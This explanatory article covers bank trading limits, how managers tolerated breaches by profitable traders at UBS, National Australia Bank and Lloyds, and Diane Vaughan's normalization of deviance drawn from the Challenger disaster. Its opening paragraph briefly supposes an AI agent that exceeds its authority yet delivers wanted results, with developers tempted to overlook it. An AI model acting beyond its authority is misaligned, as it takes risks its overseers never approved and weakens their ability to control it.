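# Tolerating limit breaches by profitable traders and the normalization of deviance

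## Trading limits and what counts as a breach

A trading limit caps the risk that a bank's trader, or a group of traders called a desk, may hold. Someone other than the trader sets it. A breach is any position or loss beyond the limit, whether or not anyone reports it, approves it afterwards or hides it. Breaches are common, and supervisors expect banks to have a routine for handling them. In several of the largest trading scandals since the 1990s, however, managers saw breaches and tolerated them while the desk was making money. One explanation is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance, the gradual process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard. Developers of AI agents (AI systems that take actions, such as running commands or using accounts, to complete a task) may be similarly tempted to overlook it when an agent exceeds its authority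 but delivers the result they wanted.

### Who sets limits, and on what

Traders risk the bank's money and often share in the profits through bonuses while the bank bears the losses, so a bank does not let them decide how much risk to take. The board of directors and senior managers authorize a maximum for the whole firm and divide it among business units, desks and individual traders. In its manual for bank examiners, the Federal Reserve advises that a bank should remain sound even if its traders use every limit in full. The manual's sections on limits, which date from February 1998, also cover limits of the wrong size. If a limit is far too large, a position can grow a great deal before senior managers hear of it. If it is so tight that traders exceed it all the time, the whole limit structure no longer restrains them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Definition of trading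 desk*, part of the international standards for bank capital, requires every desk to have defined limits and defined trader mandates (what each trader may trade), and requires senior managers to review the limits at least once a year.

The simplest limits cap the size of a position. Desks that trade shares, and contracts based on shares, often measure size by net delta. Delta measures how much a position's value changes when the price of the underlying asset changes. A desk with a net delta of $50 million gains or loses about as much as someone who owns $50 million of the shares, so it loses about $500,000 if prices fall 1%. "Net" means that the bank subtracts bets on a fall from bets on a rise. A desk that is long $300 million (it profits if prices rise) and short $250 million (it profits if prices fall) has a net delta of $50 million. The two sides may not move together as closely as the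 subtraction assumes, which is one reason to follow the Federal Reserve's advice and also limit gross positions, meaning the long or the short side taken alone. Netting also allows a false entry on one side to reduce the reported figure without changing the real risk.

Banks often set one limit for the trading day and a lower one for the night, when a desk cannot easily sell. In 2011, the desk that traded exchange-traded funds at the Swiss bank UBS could hold a net delta of $100 million during the day and $50 million overnight, according to the *Final Notice* (2012) from the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator. Daytime limits are harder to enforce. Risk specialists told the trade news site Risk.net, for *SG trader dismissals shine spotlight on intraday limit controls*, that many banks rely on daily reports and cannot monitor intraday limits effectively in real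 time. If a desk at such a bank goes far over its limit at noon but is back under it by the close, a report of closing positions will not show the breach.

Value at risk (VaR) puts different kinds of position on one scale. It estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated small share of days. Suppose a desk holds $100 million of shares whose daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1%. If those changes follow the normal bell curve, the one-day VaR at 99% is about $2.3 million (2.33 × 1% × $100 million), and the desk should lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred, or two to three times a year. VaR does not measure how much larger those losses could be. The Federal Reserve notes that some practitioners think extreme price moves are considerably more likely than the bell curve implies. VaR also changes with market volatility. If the standard deviation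 doubles to 2%, the desk's VaR doubles to about $4.7 million, and a desk with a $4 million VaR limit is in breach even if it has made no trades.

A stop-loss limit applies to losses a desk has already made, usually over a day, a week or a month. When losses reach the limit, a senior manager must have the desk hedge or sell the position. A desk that keeps making money never reaches its stop-loss limit, however large its position grows.

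Concentration limits cap the exposure to one borrower, industry or country, so that a single failure cannot do too much damage. According to *Concentration Limit Frameworks and Linkages to Risk Appetite* (2024), a white paper from the International Association of Credit Portfolio Managers (IACPM), firms use watch lists and lower sub-limits as early warnings, and their response to a breach depends partly on how easily they could sell the asset.

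Limits also differ in what happens when a trader reaches them. A trader may not exceed a hard limit, while exceeding a soft limit triggers a review of whether the position should shrink. Some banks set an advisory limit at, for example, 75% of the full one so that discussion starts early. Many limits fall somewhere between hard and soft. *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's manual, states that limits "need not be absolute", provided that traders talk to senior managers outside trading before they exceed one.

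In trading software, a limit can be a warning that traders override themselves, which is hardly a ceiling set by someone else. At Citigroup's London trading firm, a hard block stopped an order, while a soft block produced a warning that the trader could override alone, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). On 2 May 2022, a trader there entered a $444 billion basket of shares instead of the intended $58 million. The system generated 711 alerts, all but 65 of them soft, and displayed the first 18 lines. The trader clicked past the soft alerts. The firm had no hard block on an order's total value, and it sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order.

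### Offices and lines of defence

The front office trades and deals with clients. The middle office measures the desk's risk and checks its profit and loss. The back office confirms each trade with the other party, moves the money and securities, and compares one set of records with another. A mismatch is called a break. Banks split the work this way so that traders do not keep the records used to judge them.

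Banks also divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The business is the first line and must manage the risks it takes. Risk management and compliance staff, who do not report to the desk, form the second. Internal audit, the third, tests whether the other two are working. The lines do not correspond exactly to the offices. The FSA found that the first line at UBS included the Operations Division, which confirmed and reconciled trades, as well as the front-office supervisors. Product control, the finance staff who validate a desk's profit and loss, belonged to the second.

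The second line is of little use if the desk's own bosses run it. Guidelines from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, therefore bar executives of revenue-earning units from overseeing risk management. They also require the board or its risk committee to approve the hiring, removal and pay of the chief risk executive. The guidelines cover banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion, but the lower figure still applied in August 2026. Formal independence may not be enough, and Federal Reserve examiners also ask whether risk staff have the credibility to question a trader's decisions.

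### One desk, four positions

A hypothetical share-trading desk has an overnight net delta limit of $100 million. On Monday evening it holds exactly $100 million of shares, which is at the limit but not over it.

On Tuesday prices rise 5% in the last minutes of trading, and the desk closes with $105 million. This breaches the limit, even though nobody has bought anything since the rise began. The trader bought the shares within the limit, so this is not an unauthorized position, which is a position outside the trader's limit or assigned business that the trader takes without permission. The price rise that caused the breach also made the desk $5 million.

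That evening a risk system compares the position with the limit and flags the excess. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires banks to prepare daily limit reports that cover exposures, breaches and follow-up action, so by Wednesday morning people outside the desk can see the breach. Under the OCC's guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023), the bank grades the breach by severity and follows a protocol for who must be told, from the desk's managers up to the board and the OCC. The trader explains what happened, and risk staff check the explanation against the trade records, which in this case show no purchases on Tuesday. Then the desk either sells $5 million of shares or gets formal approval from a senior manager outside trading to keep the larger position for a stated time. The bank records the resolution in either case. The guidelines also call for consequences that reflect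 the magnitude, frequency and recurrence of breaches, and they don't list profit as a factor.

Another US regulation, the Volcker rule, restricts banks' trading for their own account but allows them to make markets for clients. Under the SEC's *Permitted underwriting and market making-related activities* (2023), the section of the rule on this exception, a desk is presumed to be serving only its clients' expected demand if the bank enforces suitable internal limits on it. After a breach, the bank keeps this presumption only if it acts as promptly as possible to bring the desk back into compliance and follows its written procedures for approving trades over the limit. To raise the limit instead, the bank must analyze the reasons for the change and have that analysis independently reviewed.

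Now suppose that prices stay flat on Tuesday and the trader, expecting a rally, buys another $40 million of shares an hour before the close. The trader records the purchase correctly but doesn't ask anyone for approval. The desk ends the day at $140 million, which is both a breach and an unauthorized position. The trader has not concealed it, because concealment means using false or missing records to keep a position or its result from supervisors. The limit report shows the full $140 million, and any manager who reads it can act. Approval on Wednesday might let the desk keep the shares, but Tuesday's purchase would still have been a breach.

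The same $140 million position can be proper. Say a client wants to sell $40 million of shares late in the day, and the trader phones a senior risk manager before buying them. The manager raises the desk's limit to $140 million until noon on Wednesday and confirms this in writing. This follows the procedure in *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, which calls for at least oral approval beforehand from senior management independent of trading, with written approval on file. The position is authorized and within the limit, but buying another $1 million would be an unauthorized breach. If prices fall 10% overnight, the desk loses $14 million with or without the approval, but with it, someone outside the desk has judged that the bank can bear the loss.

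In the last case the trader buys the extra $40 million without asking and enters a fictitious sale of $40 million to cancel it out. The bank's systems show a position of $100 million, but the real position is $140 million, a breach that is both unauthorized and concealed. After a 10% fall the bank has lost $14 million, while its books show a loss of $10 million. The limit report shows no breach, and detection depends on someone in the back office noticing that no buyer has confirmed the sale.

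### Rogue trading

Rogue trading is unauthorized trading that the trader conceals. Writers disagree about which part matters more. O'Reilly's *Rogue Trading*, a chapter of a handbook on product control, defines it mainly as betting beyond one's risk limits or mandate, often with concealment. *Rogue Trading at Lloyds Bank International, 1974* (2017), a history of an early scandal, defines it mainly as hiding large losses from managers. Under the second definition, a trader whose hidden bets pay off is not a rogue, which seems to match how people use the term. The same article quotes the scholar Mark Wexler's observation that nobody has yet called a trader a rogue while the trader was making money for the firm. Requiring both an unauthorized position and concealment avoids this problem, because neither depends on whether the bet won.

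In December 1973 Lloyds' head office set an overnight limit of 5 million Swiss francs for its small branch in Lugano. Marc Colombo, the branch's currency dealer, ignored it. He later testified that senior managers could not fully understand his work and that the limit was too small for it. When his bets on the dollar went wrong, he kept copies of the contracts in a box and made false entries in the accounts. By August 1974 his open position had reached $550 million, and the bank lost 222 million francs, about £33 million at the time. There is little evidence that he gained financially. By his own account, he kept trading to win the money back because his professional pride was hurt.

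Much of the evidence on how managers treat breaches comes from five later losses. JPMorgan's managers knew of the positions behind its loss, so it was not a rogue-trader case, although the traders' valuations understated the losses for a time. In the table, the Barings figure comes from O'Reilly, the UBS figure from the FSA, and the other three from totals the banks published.

| Bank and year | Loss | Did traders hide positions? |
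|---|---|---|
| Barings, 1995 | £827 million | Yes |
| National Australia Bank, 2004 | A$360 million | Yes |
| Société Générale, 2008 | €4.9 billion | Yes |
| UBS, 2011 | $2.3 billion | Yes |
| JPMorgan, 2012 | About $6.2 billion | No |

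## What it means to tolerate a breach

A manager tolerates a breach when they know about it, have the power and duty to respond, and don't respond as the bank's rules require. The required response need not be harsh. If rising prices alone pushed a desk over its limit, a manager who follows the routine steps has not tolerated the breach, even if nobody loses a bonus.

### Ignorance, negligence and permission

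Managers can tolerate only the breaches they know about. If the trader falsified the records, the manager may have had no way to find out. A manager who didn't read the limit report was negligent. Negligence and toleration can lead to the same loss, but they need different remedies. Clearer reports may help a negligent manager, but they will change little for one who tolerates breaches, because that manager has already read the report.

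Someone who knows about a breach but lacks the authority to end it is not necessarily tolerating it either. A junior analyst who spots a breach usually cannot order the desk to sell, but should tell someone who can. Reporting the breach is enough, whatever the boss does next, but an analyst who keeps quiet is tolerating it.

If a trader gets permission before exceeding a limit, there is no breach to tolerate. Approval after a breach can still be a proper response if the manager has the authority to give it and examines the position first. The hard case is a manager who approves every excess on a profitable desk within minutes, so that each breach has an approval on file but nobody has judged whether the bank could bear the risk.

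### Four breaches at UBS

Kweku Adoboli traded exchange-traded funds (ETFs, funds whose shares trade like a company's) for UBS in London. In April 2011 the bank moved his desk into a new division, and John DiBacco, who was in the United States, took over supervision from a manager who sat near the traders. DiBacco set the desk's limits at $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. The desk breached them four times between 23 June and 15 July, and the FSA found that various people in the front office heard about the breaches.

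On 23 June Adoboli emailed DiBacco that he was running a $200 million position, twice the daytime limit, and had made $6 million. DiBacco, who was in a meeting, replied, "Thanks for the update. Well done." He testified that he wrote again a few minutes later that above $100 million "I need to know before, not after" (Raghavan, *Manager tells court of 'risk seeking' on UBS desk*). He also forwarded Adoboli's email to his own boss, which he described in court as a "pretty aggressive action".

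DiBacco knew of this breach and had the authority to deal with it, so the only question is whether he did enough. The FSA gave him credit for making clear that the desk needed permission from him or the division's global head. The words quoted in court are weaker because they required only notice, and a trader who gives notice can go ahead without waiting for an answer. Both people who could give permission also ran the business that earned the profit, whereas the Federal Reserve advises banks to have someone independent of trading approve an excess. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA (2012), was harsher about the exchange and stressed that the congratulations came before the reminder. Because DiBacco did respond, but only slightly, the breach is best described as partly tolerated.

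On another occasion Adoboli asked one of his supervisors for permission to hold an overnight position above the limit, so he knew that the limit applied to him. The FSA's notice does not record whether he asked before he took the position, or what the supervisor answered. If the supervisor agreed in advance, the higher figure was the limit for that night, so there was no breach in the sense used here, although the FSA counted one.

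The other two breaches much more clearly meet all three conditions. Front-office managers knew about them, were responsible for supervising the desk, and took no specific action. They also did not investigate in detail why the desk had gone over its limit.

According to a Bloomberg report in Financial Planning on FINMA's full findings, the supervisor and line manager took no action on any of the breaches. Emails read out at the trial contradict this for 23 June, so the FSA's version is more reliable. The regulators still agree on the larger point, since the FSA found that nobody disciplined the desk for breaching its limits and that its supervisors therefore did not actively discourage or penalize risk-taking.

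DiBacco later did more. He testified that in late July he telephoned Adoboli from his holiday in Colorado and told him, "Shut everything down. I want no risk." In August, after learning that the desk had failed to book a futures trade, he sent Adoboli back to the office that evening to enter it, despite riots in London. He evidently cared about risk, but both orders addressed the immediate problem, and neither brought in anyone from outside the desk to find out how it had arisen.

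### The revenue nobody asked about

The desk's net revenue was $9 million in 2010. It rose to $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second, so the desk earned about eight times as much in six months as in all of the previous year. Managers expected some increase because the desk had moved to a new division and had higher limits. But according to the FSA, revenue grew several times more than the limits did, and the desk's line managers never asked why.

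The desk's profits were large enough, given its limits, to call for an explanation. It made $63.7 million from proprietary trading, meaning trading on the bank's own account, in the first half of 2011, according to the FINMA findings in Financial Planning. That is roughly $510,000 a day over about 125 trading days. Even if the desk had held its full $100 million daytime limit every day, prices would have had to move in its favour by an average of about 0.5% a day, counting losing days. But an ETF desk can also profit from small price gaps between a fund and the shares the fund holds, and those profits need not show up in the desk's net delta, so the figure does not prove that the desk was over its limits.

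The FSA found that product control also sought no detailed account of the rise in the desk's profits and did not analyze the size of its positions during the day, even though its positions at the close could not explain those profits. This was negligence rather than toleration, because the product controllers had a duty to ask but did not know about the breaches that a good answer would have led them to.

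### What stayed hidden

The four reported breaches did not cause the $2.3 billion loss. According to Financial Planning, about $2.1 billion of it came from bets on rising share prices, and these bets peaked at $12.1 billion on 8 August. That was some 60 times the position Adoboli had reported to DiBacco in June. His managers did not see it in the bank's figures because he booked fictitious trades that seemed to cancel the risk, some of them to internal accounts for which the system did not require a matching entry. He also entered real trades late and invented ETF trades with distant settlement dates so that no outside party would have to confirm them soon.

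These tricks left unexplained differences between the bank's records, and FINMA found that from June 2011 these sometimes exceeded $1 billion. In August Adoboli asked product control to leave a total of $1.6 billion out of the desk's reported profit and loss as booking errors, and a junior controller agreed without adequately challenging him or properly escalating the requests. On 24 August a committee discussed a mismatch of 209 million Swiss francs and decided that no money was at risk. The people involved knew that something was wrong with the records, but not that the desk was billions of dollars over its limit. On this evidence they were too trusting, which is a different failing from tolerating a breach.

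UBS also sent warnings to a manager who was no longer responsible for acting on them. After the April reorganization, some of the reports on the desk went to its previous supervisor, Ronald Greenidge, who acknowledged the warnings, while DiBacco didn't receive them. Adoboli told Greenidge in late April that he had built up $200 million. "You do know you are properly mad?" Greenidge replied, according to The Local's *Trader's boss ignored warning signs*. Greenidge testified that by then he was no longer in charge and did not know the desk's limits. If so, he knew the position but not the limit, and he didn't think it was his job to respond. A bank can let a breach continue in this way even if no single manager tolerates it.

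Nobody can now check whether a firmer response in June would have prevented the loss. FINMA believes that UBS would have caught the fraud sooner with better controls, but it was judging all the bank's failings together, including the botched handover and the unresolved differences in the records. The FSA's notice contains no estimate of what discipline over the four breaches would have achieved. It dates Adoboli's first concealment to December 2008, when the sums were much smaller, so leniency in the summer of 2011 cannot have started the concealment. A serious inquiry into how the desk made $6 million on 23 June could plausibly have exposed the false trades, because someone would have had to compare the desk's records with those of outside parties.

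### What the supervisors said in court

At Adoboli's trial in the autumn of 2012, his lawyers argued that UBS ignored breaches as long as traders made money. Their strongest evidence was an electronic chat from 14 April 2011, when Greenidge's time in charge was ending. Adoboli told him that he was finishing the day with $40 million of exposure, against an agreed overnight limit of $25 million. According to Shirbon's *UBS risk limits "didn't matter"*, Greenidge raised no questions about it, and The Local reports that he replied with one word, "again?"

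That word suggests that Greenidge recognized the breach and remembered earlier ones. When the defence put it to him that limits hadn't mattered, he answered, "That's not true", and said there had been three examples in two years. He denied tolerating any of them, but the low count doesn't settle whether he dealt with each one properly. If a one-word reply was all he did about this breach, he tolerated it.

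John Hughes, the desk's most senior trader, described the limits before DiBacco's arrival as "very, very loose". He testified that nobody had written them down, and that Greenidge would ask for the position at the end of the day and tell him to reduce it if it looked too risky for the market. Phillip Allison, a senior UBS manager, told the same jury that controls had been tight. Shirbon reported both accounts in *UBS trader knew of Adoboli's secret account, said nothing*. Neither man was a neutral witness. UBS had dismissed Hughes, and the judge warned jurors that he might have his own agenda, according to *Judge tells jurors to be cautious about senior trader's evidence in Adoboli trial*. Allison was defending the bank's reputation.

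Hughes also described reporting Adoboli to another senior trader in December 2010 for exceeding his limits. Adoboli got a telling-off, and his relationship with Hughes soured. The Independent's *Trader 'twice caught' by colleague* reported that Hughes saw Adoboli break a daily limit again in June 2011 but kept quiet because of how the first episode had gone. The reprimand seems to have discouraged Hughes from reporting breaches more than it discouraged Adoboli from committing them.

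Adoboli has told much the same story since his release from prison. In *Interview with former UBS trader Kweku Adoboli* (Greiner, 2016), he said that nobody really talked about risk limits until 2011, and that after the June emails "there was no sanction". In IBTimes UK's *Profits at any cost*, he said that in the spring of 2011 a boss advised him to push the boundaries until he got a slap on the wrist. The regulators' findings support him on the missing sanction, but not on his larger claim, made at the trial, that senior managers were fully aware of what he was doing. Hughes knew from January 2011 about the "umbrella", a hidden store of profits that Adoboli used to smooth the desk's results. Hughes told the Financial Conduct Authority (the renamed FSA) that he believed no manager above him knew of it. He also admitted "lying every day" to those managers, which is more credible than most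 of his evidence because it damaged him.

### Praise, silence and latitude for high performers

If a manager says nothing after a breach, the trader can't tell why. The manager may have missed the email or may still be deciding what to do, and a cautious trader might expect trouble later. If the manager replies with praise, the trader knows that the manager has read the message and liked the result. Praise also makes later discipline awkward, since the manager would have to punish something he had applauded. On 23 June, DiBacco was partly praising the breach itself. If the desk held the $200 million throughout the price move that earned the $6 million, a position at the limit would have made only $3 million.

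His second email, a few minutes later, corrected some of this. Five years later, Adoboli remembered the exchange as congratulations followed by a mild request to ask first next time. Pay and promotion probably mattered more than either email. According to Rappler, prosecutors said Adoboli's bonus rose from £15,000 in 2008 to £250,000 in 2010. FINMA criticized UBS for sending "misleading signals" by giving raises and bonuses to a trader who had clearly and repeatedly broken compliance rules, and for accepting him into a junior management programme.

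Psychologists have studied this kind of latitude in other settings. Edwin Hollander proposed in 1958 that members of a group earn "idiosyncrasy credit" by following its norms and being good at its tasks, and that this credit later lets them break a norm without losing their standing. In 1960 he tested the idea on 12 groups, each with four engineering students and an accomplice posing as a fifth. Each group worked through 15 rounds of a problem, and the accomplice was right in 11 of them. In some groups he also broke procedural rules the members had agreed on. The groups followed his advice more as his record of correct answers grew. He had more influence in the later rounds if he had kept the rules in the earlier ones.

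Hollander's theory only partly fits Adoboli. The accomplice gained influence by obeying the rules as well as by being right, so the experiment does not show that good results alone lead others to tolerate rule-breaking. It also measured whether students took someone's advice, which differs from whether a manager enforces a limit.

*I Don't Want to Be Near You, Unless…* (2017), by Matthew Quade, Rebecca Greenbaum and Oleg Petrenko, reports three workplace survey studies of about 1,000 people, including some 300 pairs of employees and supervisors. Unethical employees tended to have more conflict with their colleagues and to be ostracized more, but the pattern was weaker among those who performed well. Surveys cannot establish that good performance caused the leniency, and being shunned by colleagues differs from being disciplined by a boss. Still, the results make it less likely that the indulgence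 UBS showed was peculiar to one trading floor.

### Stars and rogues

In *Rogue Logics* (2014), Christopher Land, Scott Loren and Jörg Metelmann argue more radically that organizations such as investment banks value people who work in a grey zone between keeping rules and breaking them, and that these people are judged to be stars or rogues only afterwards, once the results are known. If this is right, there was no fact in June 2011 about whether Adoboli was a star or a rogue, and his managers could not have tolerated a violation, because none existed yet.

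The argument has some force for the period before April 2011. If Hughes is right that the limits were unwritten and that Greenidge judged each evening's position by feel, a trader could not always know the limit in advance. But even then there was an agreed overnight figure of $25 million, and Greenidge's "again?" makes little sense unless both men knew that $40 million exceeded it.

The argument fails for the period after DiBacco set the new limits. A $200 million position was over a $100 million limit whether it made $6 million or lost it, and DiBacco told Adoboli so on a day when the desk was making money. The criminal verdicts support this. The jury convicted Adoboli on two counts of fraud, one of which covered an earlier period in which his trading caused no provable loss. In *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith* (Keith, 2012), the judge told him that the conviction on that count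 showed his unhedged trading to have been fraudulent from the outset. The judge added that the real mark of a rogue trader is that he "ignores the rules designed to manage risk", a description that doesn't mention losing money. Three judges later refused Adoboli permission to appeal and called the case against him "overwhelming", according to The Independent's *Rogue trader Kweku Adoboli sentenced to prison loses appeal bid*.

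*Rogue Logics* is much more convincing on when people enforce the line. While the desk was making money, the known breaches brought Adoboli a telling-off, a reminder and an order to cut his risk, and his bonus went up. After the loss, UBS dismissed Hughes, Greenidge and DiBacco and clawed back or withheld more than £34 million in pay from employees involved. The regulator barred Hughes from the industry in 2014 and Adoboli in 2015. The penalties were this severe mostly because of the hidden positions, but the four reported breaches had been in the front office's emails since the summer of 2011.

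## Normalization of deviance, and whether it fits a trading desk

UBS managers heard about four breaches in roughly three weeks. At National Australia Bank (NAB), currency traders exceeded their limits about 800 times before the bank discovered a large hidden loss in January 2004, and a supervisor routinely approved the excesses that reached him. A manager who has excused a hundred breaches may no longer think there is anything to decide when the next one occurs. Diane Vaughan's concept of the normalization of deviance describes how a group gets to that point, but she developed it from a very different case, the launch of the space shuttle Challenger.

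### O-ring damage before Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan used interviews and internal documents to reconstruct what engineers and managers at Thiokol and Marshall had decided about those rings over nearly a decade.

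She found that engineers and their managers repeated the same steps. The engineers saw a sign of danger and formally acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought. They reviewed the evidence, and then they and their managers officially accepted the risk. The shuttle flew, and its safe return became part of the evidence at the next review.

The first sign of danger in flight came in November 1981, on the second shuttle mission. The designers had expected no damage to the rings, but hot gas burned away 0.053 inches of a primary ring. The engineers traced this to small holes in the putty that shielded the joint. They reasoned that the damage should be limited because a jet of gas would last only until the pressure evened out. In tests, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away, nearly twice the damage seen in flight, still sealed at about three times the pressure inside a firing booster.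 The engineers also expected the backup ring to hold if the primary failed. On these grounds they judged the joint an acceptable risk.

Because of that judgment, when erosion returned in 1984, engineers measured it against earlier flights and the margin from the tests, although the original design allowed for no erosion. In January 1985, after a launch in unusually cold weather, they found soot where hot gas had blown past primary rings. Thiokol's briefing for the next flight called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". On a flight that April, gas burned through a primary ring in a nozzle joint and damaged the backup too. Marshall then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolved the problem, but its booster manager waived it for every later flight up to Challenger's last. The group never had to go from accepting no damage to accepting a damaged backup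 ring in a single decision.

On the evening before the final launch, with a very cold night forecast, 34 engineers and managers discussed the rings by telephone. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the rings below 53°F, the temperature on the cold flight a year earlier. Marshall's managers objected that gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F, so the record did not link the damage to cold. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. The air temperature at lift-off was 36°F.

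### Why the people involved saw no violation

Vaughan began her research suspecting that managers under schedule pressure had broken safety rules, but she came to believe that the managers had followed the rules. NASA's procedures allowed waivers, and Marshall recorded the ones it gave. The procedures also required engineers to back a recommendation with numbers, and Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against launching, admitted that he could not quantify his worry about the cold. When engineers disagreed, managers were supposed to decide.

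The telephone meeting fits Vaughan's reading least well. During the break, a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, which sounds as if he was putting the customer first. Vaughan answers that the participants were applying the same standards they had applied to earlier flights, and that the case against launching was weak by those standards. This explains the decision but does not fully excuse it, because a rule that demands firm data to stop a launch, and much less to go ahead, favours launching whenever the evidence is thin.

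Production pressure affected the engineers, though in Vaughan's account nobody consciously traded the crew's safety for the schedule. NASA had won funding for the shuttle by promising cheap, routine flights, and it planned up to 24 a year. Under that pressure, it became normal to fly with known problems and work on them between missions. The O-rings were one of many risks that NASA had formally accepted, so accepting them again did not look unusual.

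The group's own culture sustained the decisions from one flight to the next. Once engineers had explained the damage, they had a theory of how the joint behaved and used it to interpret new evidence. Vaughan describes the signals as mixed, weak and, by 1985, routine. A damaged ring might be followed by several flights without damage, and once damage was common it no longer alarmed anyone.

She uses "structural secrecy" to mean the way an organization's structure keeps people from understanding what others in it know. Engineers condensed their analyses for each higher level of review, so senior officials saw a conclusion without most of the doubts behind it. Specialists in one area had little basis for questioning specialists in another. Structural secrecy differs from a rogue trader's concealment because it can happen without anyone hiding anything.

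For another case to match Vaughan's account closely, a group should recognize a departure from its own standard, review it through its usual procedures, accept it, and treat the acceptance as a precedent. The group should also believe that it is behaving properly.

### Near relations of the concept

Vaughan contrasted her account with amoral calculation, which means knowingly breaking or ignoring a rule because the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she argued that the distinction matters for policy. Heavier penalties may deter a manager who weighs costs against gains, but they do little to deter one who doesn't think he is violating anything. The two managers are also hard to tell apart from outside, because both sign the same waiver.

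In *Drift into Failure* (2011), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes organizations that move towards disaster in small steps under pressure from competition and scarce resources. One of his examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a worn part in the tail failed. Over the years, the airline had lengthened the interval between greasings of that part from about 300 flight hours to about 2,550. It could do this without breaking its standard because the standard kept changing. Dekker examines the whole system, including regulators and manufacturers, whereas Vaughan follows a particular working group and its reasoning.

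Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook attributes this to practical drift, in which daily practice slowly moves away from written procedure. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work, which causes no trouble until units have to coordinate and each assumes that the others are following the written procedure. Practical drift can happen without any warning sign for people to explain away.

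Much rule-breaking can be explained without these ideas. A trader who goes over a limit once, hoping nobody notices, knows the rule and accepts that it applies to him, and no group has changed its view of what is acceptable. In *The Dark Side of Organizations* (1999), Vaughan treated misconduct and mistake as different ways organizations go wrong, and she first used normalization of deviance to explain a mistake.

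### How well the concept travels

Researchers have since applied the term to hospitals, aviation, oil and other industries. For a 2023 systematic review of how researchers have used the concept in high-risk industries, Nejc Sedlar, Amy Irwin and colleagues searched four databases, found 33 papers that met their criteria, and coded them for recurring themes. The main themes were people coming to see a risk as normal, production pressure, culture, and a lack of bad consequences from earlier deviations. The researchers combined these into what they called a preliminary framework, which they wanted future work to test with primary data.

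The papers' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because researchers who write about normalization of deviance have usually already decided that it fits their case, and many start from a disaster. Suppose 100 plants tolerate departures from a safety rule and five blow up. A researcher who studies only those five will find tolerated departures every time, but cannot say how often such departures lead to an explosion. Hindsight also affects which decisions investigators call deviant, because they know which warning turned out to matter.

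The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 was a harder test of the concept, which seemed to describe NASA again 17 years later. The investigating board found that NASA had come to accept damage from falling foam after many flights had survived it. But Vaughan worked with the board, so this was not an independent discovery.

NAB is also a case chosen after a disaster. Outsiders know about its limit breaches because the bank lost A$360 million and had to explain why. The case can show whether the features Vaughan describes occur on a trading desk, but not how often desks with the same habits come to no harm.

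### The breaches at National Australia Bank

A currency option gives its holder the right to exchange one currency for another at a fixed rate. NAB's options desk had four traders, Luke Duffy, David Bullen, Gianni Gray and Vince Ficarra. In the second half of 2003 they built up large positions that would pay off only if the US dollar rose against the Australian and New Zealand dollars. It fell against both, and the Australian dollar rose by 14%.

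The bank commissioned the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to investigate and published the firm's findings on 12 March 2004. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, completed its own report less than two weeks later. PwC found that the traders had breached limits 800 times and had at one point held more than A$2 billion of unhedged positions, according to *Australia's largest bank shaken by speculative trading losses* (Skeers, 2004), an article on the World Socialist Web Site. The site is openly hostile to banks, but the trade publication Risk.net also reported, in *NAB publishes report on options losses*, that the traders had consistently breached their VaR limits over two years.

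Two years contain about 500 trading days, so 800 breaches would average about three every two days. If most of them fell in 2003, when Skeers counts hundreds of VaR breaches, the average that year would be closer to three a day. A desk can have more than one breach a day because it has several limits. Either rate would make breaches an ordinary part of the working day.

The desk's VaR limit was A$3.25 million. Gary Dillon, the head of foreign exchange and the traders' direct supervisor, authorized each excess without anyone judging the risk, and the figures then went to the general manager of the Markets Division and others. Skeers reports PwC's finding that nobody ever investigated the excesses. The risk management department also knew about the breaches but did not take its warnings to the chief executive.

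For about three years the bank had struggled to calculate VaR for currency options, and people generally regarded the figures as unreliable, which gave staff a reason to discount them. But the errors could have understated the risk as easily as overstated it, so they were never evidence that the desk was safe. In October 2003 the bank upgraded the system. The new figures were consistently above the desk's limits, and managers still dismissed them as unreliable, according to Risk.net's *Learning lessons from NAB*. PwC, quoted in Rajwade's *Internal control of derivatives* (2004), thought that without proper investigation or reliable VaR, good sense required the bank to have trading "carefully managed, curtailed or ceased altogether".

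Warnings also came from outside NAB. In March 2002 the rival bank ANZ raised concerns about NAB's erratic deals, and NAB's representatives threatened to stop doing business with ANZ if it shared those concerns with the rest of the industry. That August, APRA's examiners spent five days reviewing how NAB handled market risk in currency options. In a January 2003 letter, which Skeers quotes, they described a "lax approach to limit management" and "a culture of non-adherence to risk management policies".

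The letter went to the chairman and to the head of group risk management. According to Padula's (2005) teaching case, *The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, HIH and the NAB (A)*, nobody tabled the letter with the board, and the board's audit committee did not see it until May. When APRA returned in August 2003, the problems remained. Tom Karp, who worked on the matter at APRA, recalled that NAB's staff were making some progress but "weren't taking us as seriously as they should have".

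People inside the bank who asked questions met resistance. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Inside NAB's nightmare* (2005), internal auditors who queried what was happening on the desk were warned off and told that the traders were "untouchable". In October 2003, staff reported two large trades with another bank that made no commercial sense, but NAB's market risk section accepted the traders' explanation that they were raising cash.

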